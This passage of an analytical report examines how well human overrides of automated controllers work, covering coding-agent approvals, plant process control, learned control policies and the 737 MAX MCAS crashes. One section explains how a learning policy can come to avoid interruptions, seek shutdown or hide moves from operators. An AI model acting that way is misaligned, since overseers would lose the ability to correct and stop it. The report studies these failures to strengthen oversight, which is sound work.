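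This is a catch rate, which could not have been calculated from a log of ordinary approvals. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and users caught 13.6 per cent of those, then at an overall rejection rate of 3 per cent, only about one rejection in 220 would be of a dangerous command. Users could stop catching dangerous commands altogether, and the overall rejection rate would barely change.

The result should be read with some caution, partly because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without stopping, and it used the experiment to promote an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. That check was a separate safeguard, so its performance does not show how well people supervise when they approve everything automatically.

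If supervision means inspecting each action, there is therefore a strong case that experienced users supervise less. It is plausible that they also supervise better, because inspecting each action seems to catch so little, but the key measurement is missing. Researchers would need to plant harmful actions in sessions with automatic approval and count how many users interrupted before the damage was done. Even an attentive user might do badly, since a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has read it.

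## How often plant operators switch off or restrict conventional advanced control

An operator who switches off a plant controller may leave it off overnight or for six months, whereas interrupting a coding agent is a single event. Engineers therefore usually measure overrides of advanced process control (APC) by time, and their standard measure is the service factor. Published values go back more than twenty years and show that operators do override APC, but they don't capture one common form of override.

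### What the controller does, and what an operator can do to it

Suppose the column had conventional APC instead of a learned policy. The controller adjusts the flows of steam and reflux to control the impurity levels in the top and bottom products. Each flow and each impurity level has a permitted range.

If s and r are the changes in steam and reflux, in tonnes an hour, the controller's model might predict that the impurities eventually change by these percentage points:

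top impurity: 0.2s − 0.2r

bottom impurity: −0.2s + 0.1r

*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, by Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, describes how industrial controllers use a model of the process in two stages. An optimiser finds the most profitable settings that keep every variable within its limits. A second calculation then plans a series of moves towards those settings without upsetting the process, and usually passes the moves to the ordinary control loops as targets. The controller can repeat both stages every minute.

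Suppose the column uses 20 tonnes of steam and 40 tonnes of reflux an hour, and each impurity is at 0.6 per cent against a limit of 1 per cent. The products are purer than necessary, which wastes steam. The optimiser cuts steam to 14 tonnes and reflux to 32, and both impurities rise to 1 per cent. Any cheaper setting would break one of the limits. In a linear problem like this one, the best setting normally has as many binding limits as there are handles.

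An operator can switch the whole controller off and return the column to fallback control. The operator can also remove one variable from the controller, for instance by setting the reflux by hand, or narrow a permitted range. Boder reports in *Switching off* that most plants let operators do all three. Boder has 39 years' experience in the field and runs a consultancy that works on these controllers.

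Desborough and Miller write in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* that operators make hundreds of interventions in a shift, counting changes to ordinary control loops as well as to advanced process control (APC). Both worked for Honeywell, which sells control systems.

### The published figures and where they come from

*Best practices improve control system performance*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that APC was on for an average of 86 per cent of the time in a survey by Shell and 77 per cent in a study of ethylene plants by the benchmarking firm Solomon. The article takes both figures from a piece by den Bakker, Seppala and Snoeren in the spring 2002 issue of *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*, so they are more than twenty years old. It does not state how many controllers either study covered, or whether hours when a plant was shut down counted as time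 off.

AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* (2020), a guide to basic control loops, calculates the share of time a loop is in use by scoring each minute as 1 if it is in use and 0 if it is not, then averaging the scores. It rates a result above 90 per cent as good and below 50 per cent as poor. The guide warns that a loop can remain in automatic mode without controlling anything if the loop receiving its output is in the wrong mode. An analyst who checks only the first loop's mode will wrongly count it as in use.

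In a Honeywell sample of 26,000 basic loops, which Desborough and Miller date to 2000, 36 per cent were "open loop", meaning that the loop was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30 per cent of the data. Elsewhere in their paper, they put the share at almost 30 per cent and attribute all of it to operators. That goes too far, because an output can stick at a limit without any action by an operator, and they acknowledge that some loops are normally in manual, such as one used only during start-up. This sample is easily confused with a separate Honeywell survey of 11,600 loops at 18 sites, which found that about 97 per cent used the same standard algorithm.

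Desborough and Miller also estimate that as many as 30 per cent of model predictive controllers, the usual form of APC, were inoperative, and that operators had restricted a similar number so tightly that they were effectively inoperative too. They cite no survey for either estimate, but if both were right, 70 per cent of controllers would have been on and only 40 per cent would have been working effectively.

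The most alarming claims have the weakest support. According to Oil & Gas Journal, 25 per cent of APC applications fail within months of entering service, and another 40 per cent fail within about three years because they get too little support and no monitoring. Only the 10 per cent with adequate support and online monitoring deliver growing benefits. The article gives no source for these percentages, and its author was an executive at Matrikon, which sold monitoring software. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the averages from 2002. If 65 per cent of controllers were off after three years, a company whose controllers were all older than that could not average more than 35 per cent use. Either "fail" includes controllers that were on but useless, or the surveys covered unusually well-run plants.

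Newer work has produced few comparable averages. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015), Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues noted that the industry still had no consistent way to monitor model predictive controllers. They describe how Saudi Aramco, where two of them worked, tracks more than 100 controllers at 20 facilities, but they give no service factor for those controllers. They also cite a 2010 survey in which 33 per cent of Japanese users called dealing with deteriorating performance a major problem. The survey suggests that the problem persisted after the early figures were collected, but it does not show how often anyone switched a controller off.

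### Restricting a controller until it can do nothing

Boder was once called to an oil refinery where the optimiser for a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, had been off for a long time. The optimiser coordinated several controllers for the reactor and a series of distillation columns. Over time, operators had narrowed most of the permitted ranges for flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the limits on product quality and equipment. Nearly every controller was so constrained that the optimiser had nothing left to adjust. Boder says that clamping limits in this way is the most common problem he has seen with these controllers.

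The optimiser in that case was off, so a service factor would have revealed that something was wrong. Clamping is harder to find while the controller is still on. The column's service factor stays at 100 per cent whatever the operator does to its limits, so the plant needs a measure of what is holding the controller back. A limit is binding if the optimiser would go past it were it allowed to. Then, for each minute,

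utilisation = binding limits at their design values ÷ all binding limits

The plant averages this over its running time, scoring zero for any minute when the controller is off and counting a dropped handle as a limit that the operator has narrowed. The model above gives these results for the column:

| What the operator does | Steam, tonnes an hour | Reflux, tonnes an hour | Service factor | Utilisation |
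|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the design limits alone | 14 | 32 | 100% | 100% |
| Lowers the top impurity limit to 0.5% | 16.5 | 37 | 100% | 50% |
| Lowers both impurity limits to 0.5% | 21.5 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| Holds both flows within 0.1 tonnes of their present values | 19.9 | 39.9 | 100% | 0% |

When the operator lowers both impurity limits, the controller raises the steam from 20 tonnes to 21.5, whereas with the design limits it would have cut the steam to 14. Elnawawi and colleagues warn that a clamped limit can cause this kind of reversal, making the controller cut the feed or use more steam for no obvious reason. An operator who has forgotten the new limits, or never knew about them, could reasonably conclude that the controller is faulty and switch it off.

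Others have proposed similar measures. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008) recommends tracking how many handles the controller is still free to move. Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls* favors tracking how much the handles move. Either measure would reveal the clamped flows, but both can also give a healthy controller a low score. A handle may sit at its design maximum because that is most profitable, or hardly move because the plant is steady. Comparing limits with their design values avoids both mistakes if someone keeps the list of design values up to date.

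Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, made that comparison for one column on a catalytic cracker at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava over 48 hours. In the hour they describe in detail, they assessed seven binding limits. Four were at their design values, a utilisation of 57 per cent. Operators had tightened the other three, each by about 3 per cent or less of its value. They restored one of the three after 12 hours, and Vargan and colleagues recommended a closer look at the other two. Although the study was small, it shows that a refinery can distinguish a temporary restriction from one that operators may have forgotten.

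The method also ranks the binding limits by how much the best achievable result would improve if each limit moved by one unit. On the example column, raising the top impurity limit from 0.5 to 1 per cent saves 2.5 tonnes of steam an hour, or 5 tonnes an hour per percentage point. Engineers can then start with the limits at the top of the ranking.

Operators usually have a reason for tightening a limit. Vargan and colleagues describe tightening as a way to steady part of the process during a disturbance, and expect the operator to restore the limit afterwards. But Elnawawi and colleagues point out that conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten the change. The displays make forgetting more likely. The controller on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in Canada has more than 100 variables. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson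 and colleagues (2002) analysed operators' tasks and found that the usual displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not support them well in monitoring or diagnosing such controllers.

### Good and bad reasons for switching off

We can sort Boder's reasons why operators switch APC off by whether the controller was performing worse than the fallback would have. If it was, the override was justified.

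| Reason for switching off | Was the controller at fault? | Override |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong, or the process has changed since the tests | Yes | Justified |
| A limit that matters to operators is missing from the controller | Yes | Justified |
| The tuning or the economic objective is wrong | Yes | Justified |
| One part of a large controller misbehaves, and the operator switches all of it off | In part | Justified for that part |
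| The operator has had no training on it | Not necessarily | Often needless, but reasonable |
| Earlier clamping has left it unable to work | No | Unjustified |
| The operator prefers to run the unit by hand | No | Unjustified |

Boder calls missing training a legitimate reason to switch off, and from the operator's position it is. An operator who can't tell whether a controller is working properly, and who will have to deal with the consequences, is right to choose a method they understand. The controller's action may still have been correct, so a reviewer counting false overrides would include the case, but the fault lies with whoever left the operator out of the training.

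A controller that is working correctly can also look wrong to a trained operator. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one steam pressure reaches its limit. Two separate loops would bring the first moisture back to target and leave the second far from its target. APC lets the first moisture fall below target to bring the second closer, which seems like an overreaction to someone used to separate loops.

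Forbes and colleagues saw clearly better use of APC at Saudi Aramco facilities where operators attended basic training and talked regularly with engineers. This is consistent with misunderstanding causing many overrides, but facilities that train their operators probably also maintain their controllers better, which could explain the difference.

Nobody in this literature counts how often each reason applies, so a service factor is as ambiguous as any other override rate. The classification also comes largely from people who build or sell the controllers. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013), a conference abstract, claims that plants sometimes blame APC unfairly for an incident and then disable it, but the operators might have described the same incidents differently. In 1998, Honeywell visited eight sites to ask what people needed from controller maintenance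 and interviewed managers, engineers and technicians, but apparently no operators.

### Whether operators should be able to change the limits

Some plants lock many of the limits, so operators can only switch the controller on or off and change a few essential values. Boder reports that few sites do this but sees two advantages. Operators can't gradually disable the controller by clamping it, and if they switch it off, engineers have to deal with the underlying problem. Unlike clamping, which is hidden, switching the controller off visibly lowers the service factor.

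Most plants leave the limits open. Boder supports this, arguing that good operators use the limits creatively and think harder about what is constraining the plant. Safety is another argument for open limits. If the analyser that measures the top impurity fails overnight, an operator with full access can drop that one measurement and keep the rest of the controller running. An operator with only a switch must either leave the controller acting on a false reading or turn off APC entirely. Forbes and colleagues recommend considering several small controllers instead of one large one, partly so that people can switch off one without losing the others. That would make locked limits less of a problem.

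The case for open access is stronger where the purpose is effective override, because restricting a controller is sometimes the right response and switching it off may disturb the process more. Clamping is a problem because it lasts and nobody sees it. A plant can address this by recording who narrowed each limit and why, showing every narrowed limit at shift handover, and giving it an expiry time, as Herrmann proposed for interventions generally. The controller should warn the operator before a limit expires, because it might otherwise start moving the steam again while the disturbance that prompted the restriction continues.

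### Authority over profit and authority over danger

These records are good evidence that operators have real authority over routine economic control. Operators switch off expensive controllers, leave them off and narrow their limits, often against the wishes of the engineers who installed them. Consultants and vendors would have much less reason to complain about this if the override were only nominal.

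The size of the effect is much less certain. Operators did not cause all of the 14 per cent downtime in Shell's survey or the 23 per cent at the ethylene plants. The 2008 Oil & Gas Journal article lists other causes, including failed computers and networks, which cut the controller off from the process, and faulty instruments, which can force part or all of it out of service. Desborough and Miller add that plants do not usually run these controllers during start-up and shutdown. The downtime figures therefore overstate how much operators switch the controllers off, though they may understate overriding as a whole because they leave out clamping.

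None of the figures measures whether operators would catch a rare and dangerous error. Most of the faults on Boder's list recur as poor control or as moves that operators dislike, and an operator can put up with one for a week before switching the controller off. A mistaken override usually costs some profit. Nobody recorded how long operators took to respond after a controller went wrong, or how many of its errors they missed. A plant would also report an excellent service factor if its operators behaved like those Forbes and colleagues describe, who lose confidence in a controller but leave it on, hand over all responsibility to it and blame it for every problem.

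Frequent switching off does not rule out the failure with the faulty thermometer either. Operators at a plant with a service factor of 77 per cent probably know how to switch a controller off and are willing to do so when it annoys them. But a false reading that leaves the screen looking normal would not prompt them to act.

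## What is known about overrides of learned controllers in service

Companies have run learned policies on real plants for several years, but they have published much less about overriding them than refiners and vendors have about APC. The best-documented policy runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Nearly everything public about it comes from ENEOS Materials, which uses the policy, and Yokogawa, which sells it.

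### The butadiene column

Butadiene is hard to separate from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid level in the column steady while heating it as far as possible with waste heat instead of fresh steam. Changes in the weather upset this balance, and neither the conventional loops nor the plant's advanced process control could maintain it. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored report of a talk by an ENEOS manager.

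The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on a simulator of the column. As Yokogawa (2022) describes, engineers then tested the policy against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months the policy only recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy moved the valves itself for 35 days (840 hours), with no manual takeover and no off-specification product.

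After a maintenance shutdown, the policy controlled the column for most of the following year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control and that ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, with no problems related to the model, according to the manager.

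The plant has several safeguards:

- Rule-based limits restrict what the policy may do.
- The DCS alarms that the plant already had remain active.
- Existing interlocks and other safety systems can still act on their own.
- Operators can stop the policy and return to conventional DCS operation.

Only the last of these is a human override, so the other three could account for much of the four years without a serious problem.

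### What zero takeovers shows

A record with no takeovers could result from a good policy or from operators who caught none of its errors. The absence of off-specification product makes it more likely that the policy made no serious errors of the kind that affect quality.

The 840-hour (35-day) run is too short to reveal much about rare errors. If the need for a takeover arose at random once every 280 hours (about 12 days) on average, about one run of this length in 20 would still pass without one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the run therefore rules out only rates higher than that. It also provides no evidence on whether a takeover would have succeeded, because nobody attempted one.

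In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an employee at the plant recalls that operators phoned him or her several times during the 35 days to ask "if it was OK to stop the AI". They were nervous because the policy moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

These calls are more informative than the count of zero. They show that operators were watching closely enough to notice unusual moves, but they suggest that some operators did not feel free to stop the policy on their own authority. A trial meant to demonstrate continuous autonomous control also gives everyone a reason not to end it. An override that begins with a phone call takes longer and depends on somebody answering. The employee does not say what answer the operators got, or whether they needed permission or only wanted advice.

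The employee adds that operators now feel comfortable with the policy, and plant staff put its reliability at 100 per cent. Operators would stop calling if they had learned from experience that the policy's odd moves were sound, but they would also stop if they were no longer watching.

It is also unclear how long the same policy ran. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown, but later reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. If the version did change, the 35-day record comes from a policy that no longer runs the column.

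### When the fallback is a person

Staff at the plant said they had no worries about the policy because they could stop it and "go back to normal DCS operation". Conventional control had never worked on this column, so normal operation meant operators moving two valves by hand, and the fallback depends on their skill.

At four adjustments an hour, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in the 35 days. Over four years of continuous running, they would have made about 140,000 adjustments, less any that fell during shutdowns. Operators began to lose practice even before the policy took over the valves, because during the six months of recommendations they typed in settings the policy had chosen. Bainbridge described this loss of practice, and the practice factor used to estimate operator reliability would lower that estimate.

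Yokogawa counts the end of round-the-clock manual control as a safety benefit, because it reduces the burden on operators and prevents their errors. That is reasonable for routine running, but ending manual control also makes a takeover harder. Staff also say that the policy can work both valves at once, which a human cannot do. An operator who took over would probably have to return the column to an older way of running before controlling it comfortably.

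### Cooling trials that changed controllers every day

A plant can keep its fallback in working order by using it regularly. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. A learned policy ran the cooling plant for part of a university campus and for a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. The fallback was a set of hand-written rules. The policy used about 9 per cent less energy than the rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

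The rules had control by default, and the policy could take over only after an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the policy violated a constraint beyond a tolerable amount or produced no action because of a bug or conflicting constraints. The DeepMind team and Trane could also disable the policy whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Trane then had to flip the switch by hand before the policy could resume.

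Luo and colleagues do not list the buildings' managers among those who could disable the policy. This matters because the automatic triggers could detect only what somebody had written down. The team and the managers specified 59 constraints on the policy's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they found it very hard to list every unacceptable situation in advance. This is a good reason to have a human override as well as automatic ones.

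People could also have overridden this policy by mistake. Sometimes the water in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe's. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F in the pipe. Anyone who looked only at the chiller's setting would have thought the policy was breaking the limit. The policy was complying if the pipe's sensor was accurate, but if that sensor read 2°F low, the water was too warm.

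To compare the controllers fairly, the researchers alternated them daily for three months at each site. Without interruptions, this would give about 90 handovers per site, half of them from the policy to the rules. The trials therefore repeatedly tested whether the switch worked and whether the rules could run the plant from the state the policy left it in. The researchers discarded the first two hours of data after each handover in case the previous controller was still affecting the results. An operator who overrides a cooling policy may likewise have to wait for the override to take full effect.

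These scheduled handovers did not test whether anyone would notice a bad decision. They also returned control to rules, so they did not test whether human operators had lost skill through lack of practice. Unplanned handovers also occurred. Luo and colleagues mention discovering some data faults after noticing that the system had "kicked out" the policy, but they do not report how often this happened or how often anyone disabled the policy by hand.

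### Takeover counts from other deployments

The closest published figure to an override rate comes from Liveline Technologies, whose learned policies control polymer processing in automotive factories. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by company employees, reports a six-month trial at one factory. Operators overrode 23 per cent of the deployed policies, although every policy had met the company's thresholds for accuracy and process stability. The trial covered 15 policies, so 23 per cent does not correspond to a whole number of them. The figure is also a share of policies, so it does not show how often operators intervened or for how long.

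For this trial the company had removed a term from the score it uses to choose between competing policies. The full score is

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × process stability − 0.5 × distance from established settings

The last term measures the average gap between the settings a policy suggests and those in the plant's records. Gu and colleagues call it an operator-trust term and conclude that operators will not accept policies chosen without it. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) also lists operators' acceptance as a requirement for industrial use, alongside good performance. Gu and colleagues do not report an override share for the same factory with the term in place, so the size of its effect is unknown.

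The term probably reduces false overrides, since the calls at Yokkaichi suggest that unfamiliar moves make operators nervous. It could also lower the catch rate, because a policy that stays close to operators' habits will look normal even when conditions call for something different. A low override rate at such a plant would therefore be even weaker evidence of how well operators supervise.

Liveline's fallback is a conventional controller that runs continuously in parallel with the policy. It takes over if the policy is unavailable, if the policy's suggested settings fall outside the permitted range, or if an operator overrides the policy. It has taken over during model changes and in an early deployment where the settings went beyond what operators found comfortable. According to the company's own records, production continued without interruption each time, which is better evidence of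 a working fallback than the record at Yokkaichi.

Other companies mostly publicise savings and performance. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that learned controllers at the Fadhili gas plant cut steam use by 10 to 15 per cent and brought a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention", but gives no count of interventions. The decrease could be in overrides of the controllers, or only in routine adjustments that operators used to make and the controllers now handle.

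Data centres follow the same pattern. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments with energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no violations of safety or operating limits. Phaidra, which is extending its cooling agents across the liquid-cooled data centres of the cloud company CoreWeave, advertises temperature overshoots 75 to 80 per cent smaller than under conventional control. Even the savings are hard to compare between sites, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026).

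Imubit's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* advertises more than 100 controllers for refineries and gas plants and the extra profit they make. Imubit also states that operators are "able to take over at any time". This establishes that the operators have permission to take over, as the operator of the hypothetical column did.

None of these headline figures is a count of takeovers. Companies testing self-driving cars in California published their counts because the state required it, but a company that sells controllers has little reason to volunteer a number that customers might read as a count of failures. Some of the data should be easy to collect. At two Evonik plants, software recommends operating settings and a human makes the final decision, so the company could record how many recommendations operators reject. ENEOS Materials could have done the same during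 its six months of recommendations. The share of recommendations rejected would be better evidence of operators' judgement than the 35 days without a takeover, but neither company's account includes it.

### When a policy learns from being overridden

Some policies keep changing after they enter service. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling policy every day, and Liveline retrains its models about three times a quarter for each product. If the training data include overrides, the policy may learn from them in ways nobody intended.

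Suppose the column's policy can run close to its limits and earn a reward of 1 an hour, or stay further away and earn 0.9. Operators dislike close running and switch the policy off in half of those hours, which then earn nothing. If the learning method treats these as ordinary results, close running appears to be worth only 0.5, and the policy learns to avoid it. If an hour under the fallback earned 1.2 instead, close running would appear to be worth 1.1, and the policy would learn to get itself switched off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

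The operators may have wanted the controller to stay further from the limits, but the same training also reinforces any other behaviour that reduces interruptions, including moves too small for an operator to notice.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proved that some learning methods escape this problem. They compare two that estimate the value of each action from the reward r that follows it and the value of what comes next, which a factor γ slightly reduces:

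Q-learning: r + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: r + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose the reward r is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best next action is worth 10, but an operator interrupts and forces one worth 2. Q-learning records 1 + 9 = 10, as if the interruption had not happened. Sarsa records 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, and so learns to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by making the update after an interruption use an action that the policy would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every method, including those that adjust the policy directly, has such an easy fix. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes one such family, policy gradient methods, as unsafe in this respect unless modified.

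A plant would struggle to meet the conditions of the proof. The learner has to keep trying every action in every situation, which nobody would allow on a column of boiling liquid. The system also has to ignore some presses of the stop button, because if operators always interrupted the policy in a certain situation, it could never learn how to act there. The probability of ignoring a press shrinks towards zero over time. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it is c / log t at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the system ignores about 14 per cent of presses after 1,000 steps and 7 per cent after a million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the policy less chance to explore. The override is therefore partly nominal by design until the probability becomes negligible.

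*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that when several policies learn together, interrupting them may change the joint policy they learn.

The result also depends on how the plant records an override. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a change in the policy's own action, so the training data pair closing the steam valve with the fall in pressure that followed. If the data instead paired that fall with the policy's command to open the valve, which the operator had overridden by closing it, even Q-learning would learn that opening the valve lowers the pressure.

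Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted periods is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If operators step in mainly on hot afternoons that are going badly, the hot afternoons left in the data will mostly be ones that went well. Luo and colleagues trained their cooling policy only on data from periods when it was in control, but their reason was that the rules varied their settings too little for the model to learn what each setting did.

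Orseau and Armstrong also leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, and the daily alternation in the cooling trials resembles this case. A policy that could foresee the handover might save energy by letting the water warm up just beforehand, so that the rules had to cool it again. The cooling policy looked only 15 minutes ahead, so it had little opportunity to do this.

Robot developers often want a policy to learn from overrides. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) describes an assembly robot whose operator can hold down a button to replace the policy's movements with their own. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, note that people often take over when a robot errs and that these interventions supply corrective training data. Takeovers should then become rarer as the robot learns. But the method depends on good corrections, and many that Teegavarapu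 and colleagues scored were no better than the robot's own action.

Overrides don't affect what a policy learns if it finished learning before anyone could interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong point out that engineers can train a policy as usual and add the override afterwards. The policy at Yokkaichi seems to fit this description, because it learned in a simulator and Yokogawa describes the later change as a new version. If so, a takeover during the 35 days would not have changed the policy. This protection ends if engineers retrain the policy on operating records that include overrides. It also fails if the simulator included operator shutdowns that reduced the reward.

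Even a frozen policy can counteract an override without having learned to resist it. If the operator sets the column's reflux by hand but leaves the policy controlling the steam, the policy will respond to the changed temperatures by moving the steam valve, which may cancel much of the effect the operator wanted.

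## Accidents in which an override existed and failed

Even a controller that follows rules written by engineers, rather than learned ones, can counteract an override. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, the automatic trim on a Boeing 737 MAX kept lowering the aircraft's nose after the pilots had corrected it, and all 189 people aboard died. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The pilots of both flights had switches that could stop the trim. Such accidents provide some of the most detailed evidence of how an override fails, because flight recorders record the actions of pilots and automation to the second.

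### Automatic trim that resumed after each correction

Pilots raise an aircraft's nose by pulling the control column. To avoid pulling constantly, they adjust the trim by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. An electric motor tilts it when a pilot presses a switch on the control wheel. If the motor malfunctions, the pilots can disconnect it with two cutout switches, but they then have to turn a large wheel by hand to tilt the stabiliser.

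The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose. It acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

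A pilot could interrupt MCAS by pressing the trim switch. However, MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still indicated a steep angle, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), states that each activation could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and that two activations without correction were enough to reach the limit of its travel. Pulling the column normally stops the motor from lowering the nose, but Boeing had designed the system to disable that protection while MCAS was operating.

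Another Lion Air crew encountered the fault on the same aircraft the day before the crash. Engineers had just replaced the left sensor, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. The first officer, who was flying, found the column too heavy to hold, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used the cutout switches to disconnect its motor. When he reconnected the motor a few minutes later, the nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. They had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem.

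The next morning's flight took off at 06:20 local time. The captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall as the nose lifted, and it shook for most of the flight. MCAS first activated at 06:22:33, when the flaps came up, and ran for ten seconds. The crew lowered the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, but raised them at 06:25. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it each time and kept the aircraft under control, while the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

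At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over but did not mention that he had been trimming the nose up after every activation. The trim setting was then 5.4 units, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

| MCAS starts | MCAS runs for | First officer then trims for | Trim after MCAS | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | – |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb |
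| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

MCAS ran for 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed for 10. By 06:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The pull on the control column eventually reached 103 lb, above the 75 lb that the regulations allow for a short two-handed effort.

A log that counted overrides would have recorded more than 20 by the captain and several by the first officer, but not how much of each MCAS movement the pilot reversed, which was the difference between them. Counting operator interventions at a plant could hide the same difference if the controller resumes afterwards.

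The pilots had little help working out the cause. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and the training. The cockpit displayed warnings about airspeed, altitude and control feel, all caused by the one bad sensor. A message that the two sensors disagreed would have identified the cause, but Boeing's software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Air traffic control also gave the crew eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem.

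### What certification assumed about the pilots

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Both captains did begin pulling the column within about three seconds of the first activation, but that was not enough. The captain of the accident flight did not use electric trim until MCAS had run for ten seconds, and neither he nor the first officer ever recognised that they should use the cutout switches.

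Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure. As KNKT points out, the stabiliser moves continuously in a typical runaway, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts and stopped when the pilots used their switch. The movement therefore looked like a different fault, or like one they had already corrected.

The simulator tests could not have revealed this. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have done but did not simulate the bad sensor that set it off, so the test pilots felt the nose drop without a shaking column or conflicting instruments. Boeing's engineers and pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would trim out each one. During development, Boeing raised MCAS's limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. KNKT found that no simulator test had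 let MCAS move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees, although the NTSB records that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change.

Boeing relied on one sensor because it expected pilots to correct an unintended activation, although it had not tested that override. For the same reason, it classified the hazard as "major", which allows a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. The next category up, "hazardous", allows one in 10 million. KNKT roughly estimated from a single failure that the sensor failed about once in a million hours, which would be acceptable for a major hazard but ten times too often for a hazardous one.

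### When the cutout worked and the aircraft still crashed

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches, but the plane still crashed.

The left sensor on that flight read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS activated again. He cancelled the second activation completely, but some of the movement from the first remained. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then used them. This stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser but left it where it was, so the pilots had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level.

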